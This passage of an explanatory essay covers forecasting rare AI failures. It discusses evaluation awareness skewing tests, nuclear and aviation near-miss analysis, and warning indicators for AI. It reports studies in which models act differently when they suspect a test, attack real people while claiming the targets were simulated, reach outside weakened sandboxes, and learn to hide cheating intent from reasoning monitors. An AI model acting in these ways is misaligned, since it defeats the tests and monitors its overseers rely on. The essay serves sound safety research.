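Severe failures are likely to be rarer than either limit, partly because developers tend to notice and correct the common ones. They may also require a combination of user, request and access that appears in none of the replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling, and a tail forecast is another option, but both can miss a kind of query that the sample does not contain. OpenAI presents deployment simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other work on rare risks, and its *How we measure alignment*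 (December 2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### When a model suspects a test

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of test cases. Let pₛ be its probability of failure when it suspects one and pᵤ its probability when it does not. The test measures

a pₛ + (1 − a) pᵤ

In real use, the model seldom suspects a test, so its failure rate is close to pᵤ. If suspicion makes the model behave better, pₛ is smaller than pᵤ and the test underestimates the failure rate. More trials make the estimate more precise but don't correct this bias.

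For example, a model might fail once in 1,000 cases when unsuspecting and never when suspicious. If it suspected 96% of test cases, the measured rate would be one in 25,000. The same problem affects every method of estimation. In three million trials without a failure, the model would be unsuspecting in only 120,000, so the rule of three would give a bound of one in 40,000 instead of one in a million. Importance sampling would accurately estimate the failure rate under test, but not the rate after release. A tail forecast would extrapolate from scores that were already too low.

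Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether an exchange was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
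| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The copy classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". A replayed conversation has no such clues because a real user wrote the messages.

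These rates come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own traffic, so a later model might detect clues that GPT-5.2 missed, such as earlier replies written by another model. The rates are also averages over ordinary conversations. A tester who wants to know what an agent would do with stolen passwords will find few examples in chat records and will probably have to invent the scenario, which again makes the test easier to recognise.

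Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model's behaviour did not necessarily change in those runs.

Anthropic has tried to measure the influence of evaluation awareness by examining models' internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the audit's results.

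### Does suspicion always improve behaviour?

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and covert misbehaviour increased. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the added sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but a fivefold drop would make a test result seriously misleading.

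Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed both that the benchmark was a test and what it measured.

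A model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing around it is real. During a test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

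Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what the model thinks the test is for and whether it thinks its actions have real consequences. A developer can estimate the effect for common behaviours by running the same cases with and without signs of a test. But for a behaviour that occurs once in a million cases, measuring the effect would be as hard as measuring the behaviour itself.

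Many measurements of awareness also depend on models writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored.

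This matters for deployment simulation because its graders for dishonesty read the model's reasoning. For instance, they flag a fabricated fact when the reasoning shows the model knew it was unsupported. If a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, the graders would flag fewer cases both in the rehearsal and after release, so the forecast would appear accurate even if the model lied as often as before.

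## How do other industries learn from near misses?

Tests and rehearsals are of little use for estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Industries with rare but severe accidents also study near misses, or precursors, in which part of an accident sequence occurred but the disaster did not. The nuclear power industry developed a method for estimating the probability of a disaster from near misses soon after it had overlooked an unusually clear warning.

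### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio cut off the feedwater to one of its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, although a gauge showed the system filling up. After about 25 minutes, an operator realised what had happened and closed a second valve, which stopped the leak before it damaged the reactor.

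On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also lost its feedwater, and its relief valve also stuck open. Closed valves had disabled both backup feedwater systems (NRC, *IE Bulletin 79-05A*, 1979). The operators took more than two hours to stop the leak, and by then part of the reactor core had melted. The two events started almost identically, according to the introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), an account by the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse.

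The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) says that managers at Davis-Besse learned from the event at their plant but did not share the lesson with other plants. The NRC's records do include a report of the event, so the regulator had at least some of the information. The operators at Three Mile Island still had no warning that a similar event could happen at their plant.

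In 1978, a review committee advised the NRC to analyse precursors as they occurred. Work on what became the Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in June 1979, less than three months after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Event trees

The programme's main tool is the event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works or fails. Suppose a reactor loses its feedwater once a year on average. Backup pumps then fail one time in 1,000, and if they do, emergency cooling fails one time in 20. The tree has three paths:

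- The pumps work, and the core is safe.
- The pumps fail but emergency cooling works, and the core is safe.
- Both fail, and the core is damaged.

The probability of the last path is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or one in 20,000 for each loss of feedwater. If a reactor loses feedwater once a year, that is an average of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The probability at each branch must account for the earlier failures. If one faulty power supply could disable both the pumps and the emergency cooling, the chance of losing the emergency cooling after the pumps had failed would be much higher than one in 20.

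After an event at a nuclear plant, analysts calculate its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that it would have ended in core damage given what went wrong. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and give the remaining barriers their usual probabilities of failing. For example, a loss of feedwater might score one in 20 if the backup pumps also failed, and one in 20,000 if they worked. The second score is above zero because the pumps could have failed.

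Some precursors involve no emergency. If a test shows that the pumps had been out of order for a month, the chance of losing feedwater during that month was about 1/12. Multiplying this by 1/20 gives an added core damage probability of about 0.4%.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event with a probability of at least one in a million by either calculation, and a significant precursor as one with a probability of at least one in 1,000. The threshold can be higher for a reactor shutdown, which must be worse than an ordinary loss of feedwater or of the system that condenses steam. A contractor fully reviews 100 to 200 plant reports a year for the programme and screens out about 85% of them.

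The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored one in 1,000, just enough to count as significant. The plant appears seven times on the NRC's list of significant precursors. Its last entry, from 2002, involved a corroded reactor lid and other faults, and scored six in 1,000. No plant had another significant precursor between then and July 2024. But the NRC documented 138 precursors of all sizes in one decade, so it had many events to study even without an accident.

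### From near misses to an accident rate

To estimate how often accidents happen, analysts can add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the exposure. If the precursors have probabilities c₁ to cₖ and the reactors ran for T reactor-years, then

estimated accident rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / T

Suppose 100 reactors run for five years, or 500 reactor-years, without an accident. In that time they have one precursor with a 5% chance of leading to an accident, one with a 0.4% chance and twenty with a 0.01% chance each. These probabilities add up to 0.056, and dividing by 500 gives about one accident in 8,900 reactor-years, or one about every 90 years for the whole fleet. With the rule of three, we could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 170 reactor-years.

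The precursor estimate is much more informative, but it relies on the probabilities in the event tree. It can also depend heavily on one event. Without the 5% precursor, the estimate in this example would be about nine times lower.

### The 1982 estimate

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied this method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they judged significant. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or one in every 220 to 590 reactor-years.

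*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) lists the 52 probabilities needed to reconstruct the upper figure. They add up to about 1.94, which is divided by the 432 reactor-years of operation. The original study had searched thousands of reports, but three events account for most of the total. Three Mile Island contributes 1 because the accident happened. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco together contribute another 0.64, and the other 49 events contribute only 0.3 in total.

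Before the estimate was published, some reviewers questioned whether the study had used the right kind of probability, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Draft Report* (Bernero, 1982). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, then did its own analysis and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high (NRC, 1983).

The Browns Ferry fire shows how the two teams could disagree so strongly. It began in 1975 when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled much of the cooling equipment. The reactor had pumps that could cool the core at high pressure. If those failed, operators would have to lower the pressure and use other pumps. The two teams gave these barriers very different chances of failing:

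| Barrier | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 100% | 5% |
| Lowering the pressure | 25% | 6% |
| Low-pressure cooling | 10% | 1% |
| **Probability of core damage** | **39%** | **Under 0.4%** |

These three judgements account for most of the hundredfold difference in the result. Nobody could rerun the fire to see which team was right. Neither review was fully independent, because INPO's reviewers worked for an industry that would benefit from a lower figure, and Basin and colleagues worked for the contractor that had done much of the original study.

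Basin and colleagues concluded that the method was reasonable for ranking precursors but that its estimated accident rate was only a rough indicator of past performance. Even the ranking depended on who did the analysis. One event ranked 44th in the original study and second in the analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), while another fell from ninth to 42nd.

The accident record could not settle the argument either. One accident in 432 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one in 17,000 reactor-years to one in 78. That range easily includes a rate of about one in 6,700, which is 30 times lower than the study's upper figure.

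### Counting the same risk several times

INPO also objected to adding an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that didn't happen. The example with the feedwater pumps shows why this is a problem. Suppose the pumps fail only because they are out of order 0.1% of the time. In 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is one. The estimator would add up these contributions:

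| Event | Expected amount | Probability of core damage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater lost, pumps work | 19,980 events | 1/20,000 each | 1.0 |
| Pumps out of order, feedwater not lost | 20 reactor-years | 1/20 per year | 1.0 |
| Feedwater lost, pumps fail, emergency cooling works | 19 events | 1/20 each | 0.95 |
| Core damage | 1 event | 1 | 1.0 |

The total is almost four accidents instead of one. Each row is a fair estimate of the same risk, so adding them counts that risk four times. The NRC's current threshold for shutdowns would exclude the first row, but the other three would still add up to almost three times the true rate.

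Using only one row would avoid this. Minor events are so common that their number is known precisely, but estimating an accident rate from them requires assumptions about every remaining barrier. Counting accidents requires no such assumptions, but the count is usually zero.

Statisticians have proposed other ways to combine the evidence. A Los Alamos conference paper, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, uses precursors from 1990 to 1993 to compare the simple sum with three alternatives and see how much the sum's "positive bias" matters in practice. Because nobody knows the true accident rate, readers can tell from the comparison how much the methods differed but not which was most accurate.

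The method can also underestimate risk. Analysts may overlook a precursor, or the event tree may leave out a way for the accident to happen. Minarick and Kukielka warned that the 1982 estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

Repairs make past estimates less relevant to the future. Plants made many changes after the accident at Three Mile Island, and *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives an estimate for 1980 and 1981 of 0.16 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, about a tenth of even the lower 1982 estimate for the previous decade. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident of that kind. At the lower 1982 rate, there would have been about seven. The 1982 estimate could still have been right for the 1970s, because the reactors and their operators' training have changed.

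### Getting people to report

An estimate based on near misses also depends on people reporting them. The law requires American nuclear plants to report failures of safety equipment, and the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at each plant. Sattison describes compliance as almost total. Even so, the programme changed its selection rules and models so often that Sattison advises against using its reports to judge the overall trend in risk.

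Aviation took a different approach after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US government's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots and others. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that a pilot who reports a possible violation can avoid having their licence suspended. This encourages people to admit mistakes but also affects which ones they report. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that pilots have become more willing to report.

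Findings from reports also have to reach officials who can act on them. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. Their findings did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Many safety programmes have assumed that reducing minor accidents will also reduce disasters. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator who wrote in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle. If the ratio were fixed, halving the small accidents would halve the large ones.

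Heinrich's original records have not survived, and later evidence gives little support for a fixed ratio. *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that in Finnish construction, deaths tended to be more common when other accidents were less common. Underreporting of minor accidents might explain part of this, but a manager who relied on the number of minor accidents would still have been misled.

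In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Measures that prevent falls and hand cuts do little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid, as one did at Texas City.

Simple counts of nuclear precursors have a similar weakness. Sattison reports that precursors were about as frequent in 1980 and 1981 as in the previous decade, although the estimated accident rate had fallen more than tenfold. Individual precursors had become less dangerous, partly because fewer of them involved several failures.

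A minor event is useful evidence about a disaster if both involve the same sequence of failures. The Davis-Besse event was a good warning because the same valve failure, followed by the same confusion, could destroy a reactor. An event tree shows this connection and gives each minor event its own probability of leading to a disaster, instead of assuming one ratio for all of them.

### When a near miss is reassuring

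A near miss shows both that something went wrong and that it did not end in disaster. The National Academy of Engineering calls such events "inherently ambiguous" for this reason. Suppose an engineer thinks that a certain fault causes a disaster either half the time or once in 100 times, and considers these equally likely. The average chance of disaster is then 25.5%. If the fault occurs harmlessly, the average falls to about 17%, so the engineer can reasonably be slightly reassured about that fault.

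But the event may also show that the fault is more common than the engineer thought. If the engineer expected it once in ten years and now learns that it happens every year, the expected number of disasters per year rises more than sixfold, from about 0.026 to 0.17. Someone who notices only the harmless outcome would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to judge a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more favourably than the one whose mission failed, although both had made the same decisions.

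In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a dust storm was likely. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on. They judged the situation less risky, even though they had been told the odds of damage, which the earlier escapes did not change. The decisions were hypothetical, but engineers have made similar mistakes with real spacecraft.

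The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. According to the National Academy of Engineering, foam had struck the shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Managers had come to see the strikes as normal because earlier ones had not destroyed a shuttle. But even 65 missions with harmless strikes would be compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 4.5% per such mission.

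In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became more cautious after a near miss when its description emphasised how close the disaster had come, rather than that it had been avoided. Writing "the valve stuck open and one operator noticed" in a report may therefore be more useful than writing "the operators resolved the problem".

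### The *Titan* submersible

The submersible *Titan* had a monitor designed to warn of hull failure. Its owner, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors to detect cracking and strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed under pressure. On 18 June 2023, the hull collapsed during a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard.

In reports published in 2025, the US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board traced the first serious warning to a dive on 15 July 2022, when those aboard heard a loud bang as *Titan* returned to the surface. The strain readings changed on later dives, consistent with layers of the hull having separated. OceanGate's chief executive attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame, and the company continued to use the vessel.

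The Safety Board concluded that OceanGate analysed the data incorrectly and so did not realise it needed to take *Titan* out of service. The Coast Guard found that the company should have acted on the readings in 2022. It had 11 months, more than enough time to inspect or retire the hull. But no outside body had certified *Titan*, and no rule required OceanGate to stop diving when the readings changed. This left the decision to people who had already found a harmless explanation, which is one reason to agree on a stopping rule before a warning occurs.

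### What AI developers have

To estimate the rate of AI disasters from near misses, a developer would need to know the accident sequences, the barriers and the amount of exposure. Exposure is the easiest to measure because developers can count the queries and agent runs on their own systems. They usually cannot count them for open-weight models that other people run.

Developers also know many of the barriers, such as permissions, sandboxes, monitors and human approval. They can test how often some of these fail, but the failures may not be independent, especially if the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model. Unlike a broken pump, an agent that gets past one barrier may also deliberately try to get past the next.

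Accident sequences are much less certain for AI than for nuclear power. Before nuclear engineers began to score precursors, they had a clearly defined accident, core damage, and had mapped many of the ways it could happen. AI developers can describe how an agent might steal a password or escape a sandbox, but they know much less about how those events could lead to a catastrophe. The National Academy of Engineering warns that for a new technology it may be impossible even to define precisely which precursors people should report.

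Anthropic found that Claude models had attacked real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a billion similar runs would produce about 43,000 attacks. If one such attack in a million led to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.04, but if one in 100 did, it would be more than 400. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the probability that an attack leads to a catastrophe, which is unknown.

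## Which warning signs exist for AI, and would they come in time?

Nobody can yet say how often an attack by an AI agent would lead to a catastrophe, but developers can watch for changes that should come before one. Some indicators measure what a model can do, some measure what it tends to do when it has the opportunity, and others track developments in AI research or society.

### Dangerous capabilities

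A model that is unable to help build a weapon poses no danger in that respect, whatever its tendencies. Tests of ability can therefore give a warning before any misbehaviour occurs.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds a warning system on such tests. The company identifies foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sets a critical capability level at the minimum abilities the harm would require. For each level, it also sets an alert threshold, which should be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch significant but less extreme risks.

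Google DeepMind calls the margin a safety buffer. In a simple version, it has to cover the progress expected between assessments and any error in the test:

alert threshold ≤ critical level − (monthly progress × months between assessments) − test error

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the critical level is a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, a company tests its models every four months, and the test can underestimate a model by 5 points. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 55. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the threshold has to fall to 35. Google DeepMind provides for more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress makes the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level too small. A test can underestimate a model because users later get more out of it than the testers did, by giving it better tools or more computing time. Google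 DeepMind tries to include such help in its own tests.

An alert leads to a closer review, and if the reviewers decide that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a way to dismiss a warning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. When judging misuse risk, the company may also consider whether rival models are already as capable and as poorly protected, since one more release would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, the industry could pass a critical level without any single release appearing to add much risk.

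A threshold also needs a stated value. In one of Anthropic's trials, teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. If nobody states the number in advance, a company can accept each new model because it is only slightly worse than the last.

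### Tendencies

A model with a dangerous ability may never use it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) measured what agents do when they have the chance, by giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the model finish its task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test had 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions could be urgent, but they never told or permitted the model to leave the sandbox. A second, well-secured sandbox around the first protected real systems.

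Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, the margin of error on the 3.1% figure would be about 0.8 percentage points, but it is somewhat wider because many scenarios share a type of sandbox. The difference between the two newer models could therefore be chance, but the fall from 39% is much too large to be.

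The size of the improvement depends on which behaviour you count. 杨 gives a stricter measure, use of outside resources without reasonable justification, which fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Someone who tracked only this measure would think the problem nearly solved, but the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios.

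These percentages apply only when a sandbox is faulty and there is something tempting outside it, and Siren doesn't measure how often that happens in real use. They also depend on the instructions. When the researchers described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68–96%. With this and two other safeguards, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for five other models. (By the rule of three, zero in 1,700 scenarios still allows a rate of nearly 0.2%.)

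### Signs in research and society

Some warnings may appear outside any one model. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose looking for "canaries", which are early signs of major advances in AI or of harm from language models to political systems. They ask experts to draw a causal graph together, with arrows from each development to the ones it makes possible. A development is a promising canary if it comes early and many paths to the outcome run through it. For example, fake voters and personalised propaganda might both require cheap, fluent text, so that would have been worth watching for. The graph can only contain paths the experts have thought of, which is also the main weakness of event trees.

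The pace of AI research is another possible sign, since faster research leaves less time between a warning and the next model. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic did not declare that one of its thresholds for autonomous AI had been crossed, and Mowshowitz cites this estimate to argue that it should have. Again, people could agree on the measurement but disagree about whether it was a warning.

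The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list signs of an attack in advance and then look for evidence of them. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a wrong goal that training failed to reveal, and a gradual loss of good behaviour. The evidence determines a warning level:

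| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, with harm at scale |

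The scale gives companies and governments a common vocabulary, but it can be hard to apply. A single agent that deceived its operators, took resources without permission and resisted shutdown would fit part of level 4, even if it was an isolated case and so belonged at level 2. The levels also don't account for how much AI is used, so growth in use could raise the level even if agents behaved exactly as before. The institute has already found evidence of all seven indicators, some of it from real use, so only their frequency or severity can now distinguish a dangerous year from an ordinary one.

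### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator lies on a causal path to the harm. Stealing a password is a step that many attacks require, whereas writing a menacing poem probably isn't. The indicator must also appear early enough for people to act, and seldom appear when there is no danger. These two requirements conflict. An agent's attempts to leave a sandbox come earlier than its misuse of what lies outside, but most of them lead to no harm.

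The last requirement is the hardest to meet in AI, because developers can train a model to stop showing the sign. Unlike a reactor gauge, a model can learn from its operators' reactions. Training that removes the cause of the bad behaviour also removes the sign and makes the model safer, but training may instead remove only the sign and leave the cause in place.

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals a warning sign in 90% of those models and in 5% of harmless ones. If a model shows no sign, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to

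(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose developers train against the sign until only 10% of the dangerous models show it, without changing the tendency itself. The probability after a clean test becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

The test produces far fewer alarms than before, but passing it now means almost nothing.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, shows that training can remove a warning sign without removing the misbehaviour. Their model could cheat on programming tasks, and it often wrote down its intention to cheat, which a second model could detect. When they penalised the model for such thoughts and trained it long enough, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. They recommended against strong penalties on a model's written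 reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

The fall in Anthropic's sandbox figures could be due to improved training, to models recognizing that they are being evaluated, or to both. According to 杨, Anthropic thinks that training models to respect boundaries may have helped, but it has not fully established the cause. After an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and evaluation awareness. When Anthropic recreated another incident, its newer models did harm less often, and those that did had first stated that their surroundings were simulated.

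Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release and uses the results to decide what to address. This is a good use of a test, but it indirectly favours changes that improve Siren results, even if no model trains on the scenarios. The results can then become a less reliable warning sign. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some scenarios secret from the people who train the models, and by checking whether behaviour also improves in situations that look quite different.

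### Is dangerous change gradual?

An alert threshold works only if a model passes through the buffer before it reaches the critical level. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) gives reason to doubt that models always will. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and larger models did much better. Researchers could not have predicted that size from the smaller models' results.

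Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the model must get every one right. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability s^50:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
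|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

Success on a whole task seems to appear suddenly, even though the ability to do a single step improves gradually. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, several well-known jumps in performance became smooth curves.

This helps forecasting, but the jumps can still be dangerous. If an attack also needs 50 correct steps, the attacker's chance of success rises just as suddenly. Testers who measure only completed attacks will see almost nothing until late. Indicators of dangerous ability should therefore include partial progress, because scoring the separate steps can reveal the rise earlier.

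Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain why some abilities appear suddenly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain value, even with scores that gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models briefly on a task and saw the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. They could then predict its appearance in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This gives useful warning, though a company that increases computation tenfold between models would need more.

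There is less reason to expect tendencies to change gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In the sandbox results, the rate of outside use fell suddenly, by a factor of 12, between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. That change was an improvement, but a different training run could presumably make a tendency worse by as much. The last model's behaviour is therefore a weak guide to the next one's, and a developer has to measure each new model.

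### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that work without a detailed understanding of the system. Many systems return to balance after a disturbance, as a lake may clear again after a storm washes in mud. Near a tipping point, the forces that restore balance weaken and recovery takes longer. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues proposed this slower recovery, known as critical slowing down, as a general warning sign in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

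In the simplest model, a fraction φ of each disturbance remains after one time step, and a new random disturbance arrives. If d is the system's distance from balance, then

next d = φd + random disturbance

and if the random disturbances have variance v, the variance of d settles at v/(1 − φ²). As φ approaches 1, both the recovery time and the variance rise sharply.

| Fraction remaining (φ) | Steps to recover halfway | Variance of d |
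|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3v |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3v |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50v |

So an observer could notice longer recoveries and wider swings without knowing where the tipping point is. Researchers studied records of lakes, fisheries and ancient climates from before they collapsed or changed abruptly, and often found these signals.

*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why this evidence can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems whose conditions were not deteriorating, so no tipping point was approaching. A few collapsed anyway, after an unlucky series of random disturbances. When they examined only those few, the usual statistics gave warnings much too often. A system that collapses by bad luck has usually drifted far from balance first, and this drift looks like slow recovery and rising variance.

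Studies that select only collapsed systems overstate how well a warning signal works. They also can't show how often the signal appears without a collapse. If 8 out of 10 collapsing lakes show rising variance, but so do 200 out of 1,000 lakes that stay healthy, only 8 of the 208 lakes with the signal, or about 4%, will collapse. Investigators could make the same mistake after an AI disaster, because they will probably find odd behaviour in the records from before it. To tell whether that behaviour was a warning sign, they would have to search the records of uneventful months just as carefully.

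Critical slowing down is also a poor warning sign for AI models. Detecting it requires frequent measurements of one system as its conditions slowly change, but developers replace models every few months, and a new model may never have been close to the old one's equilibrium. The method might suit a system that persists across models, such as a market in which many agents trade, but a large enough shock could still cause a collapse without any slowing beforehand.

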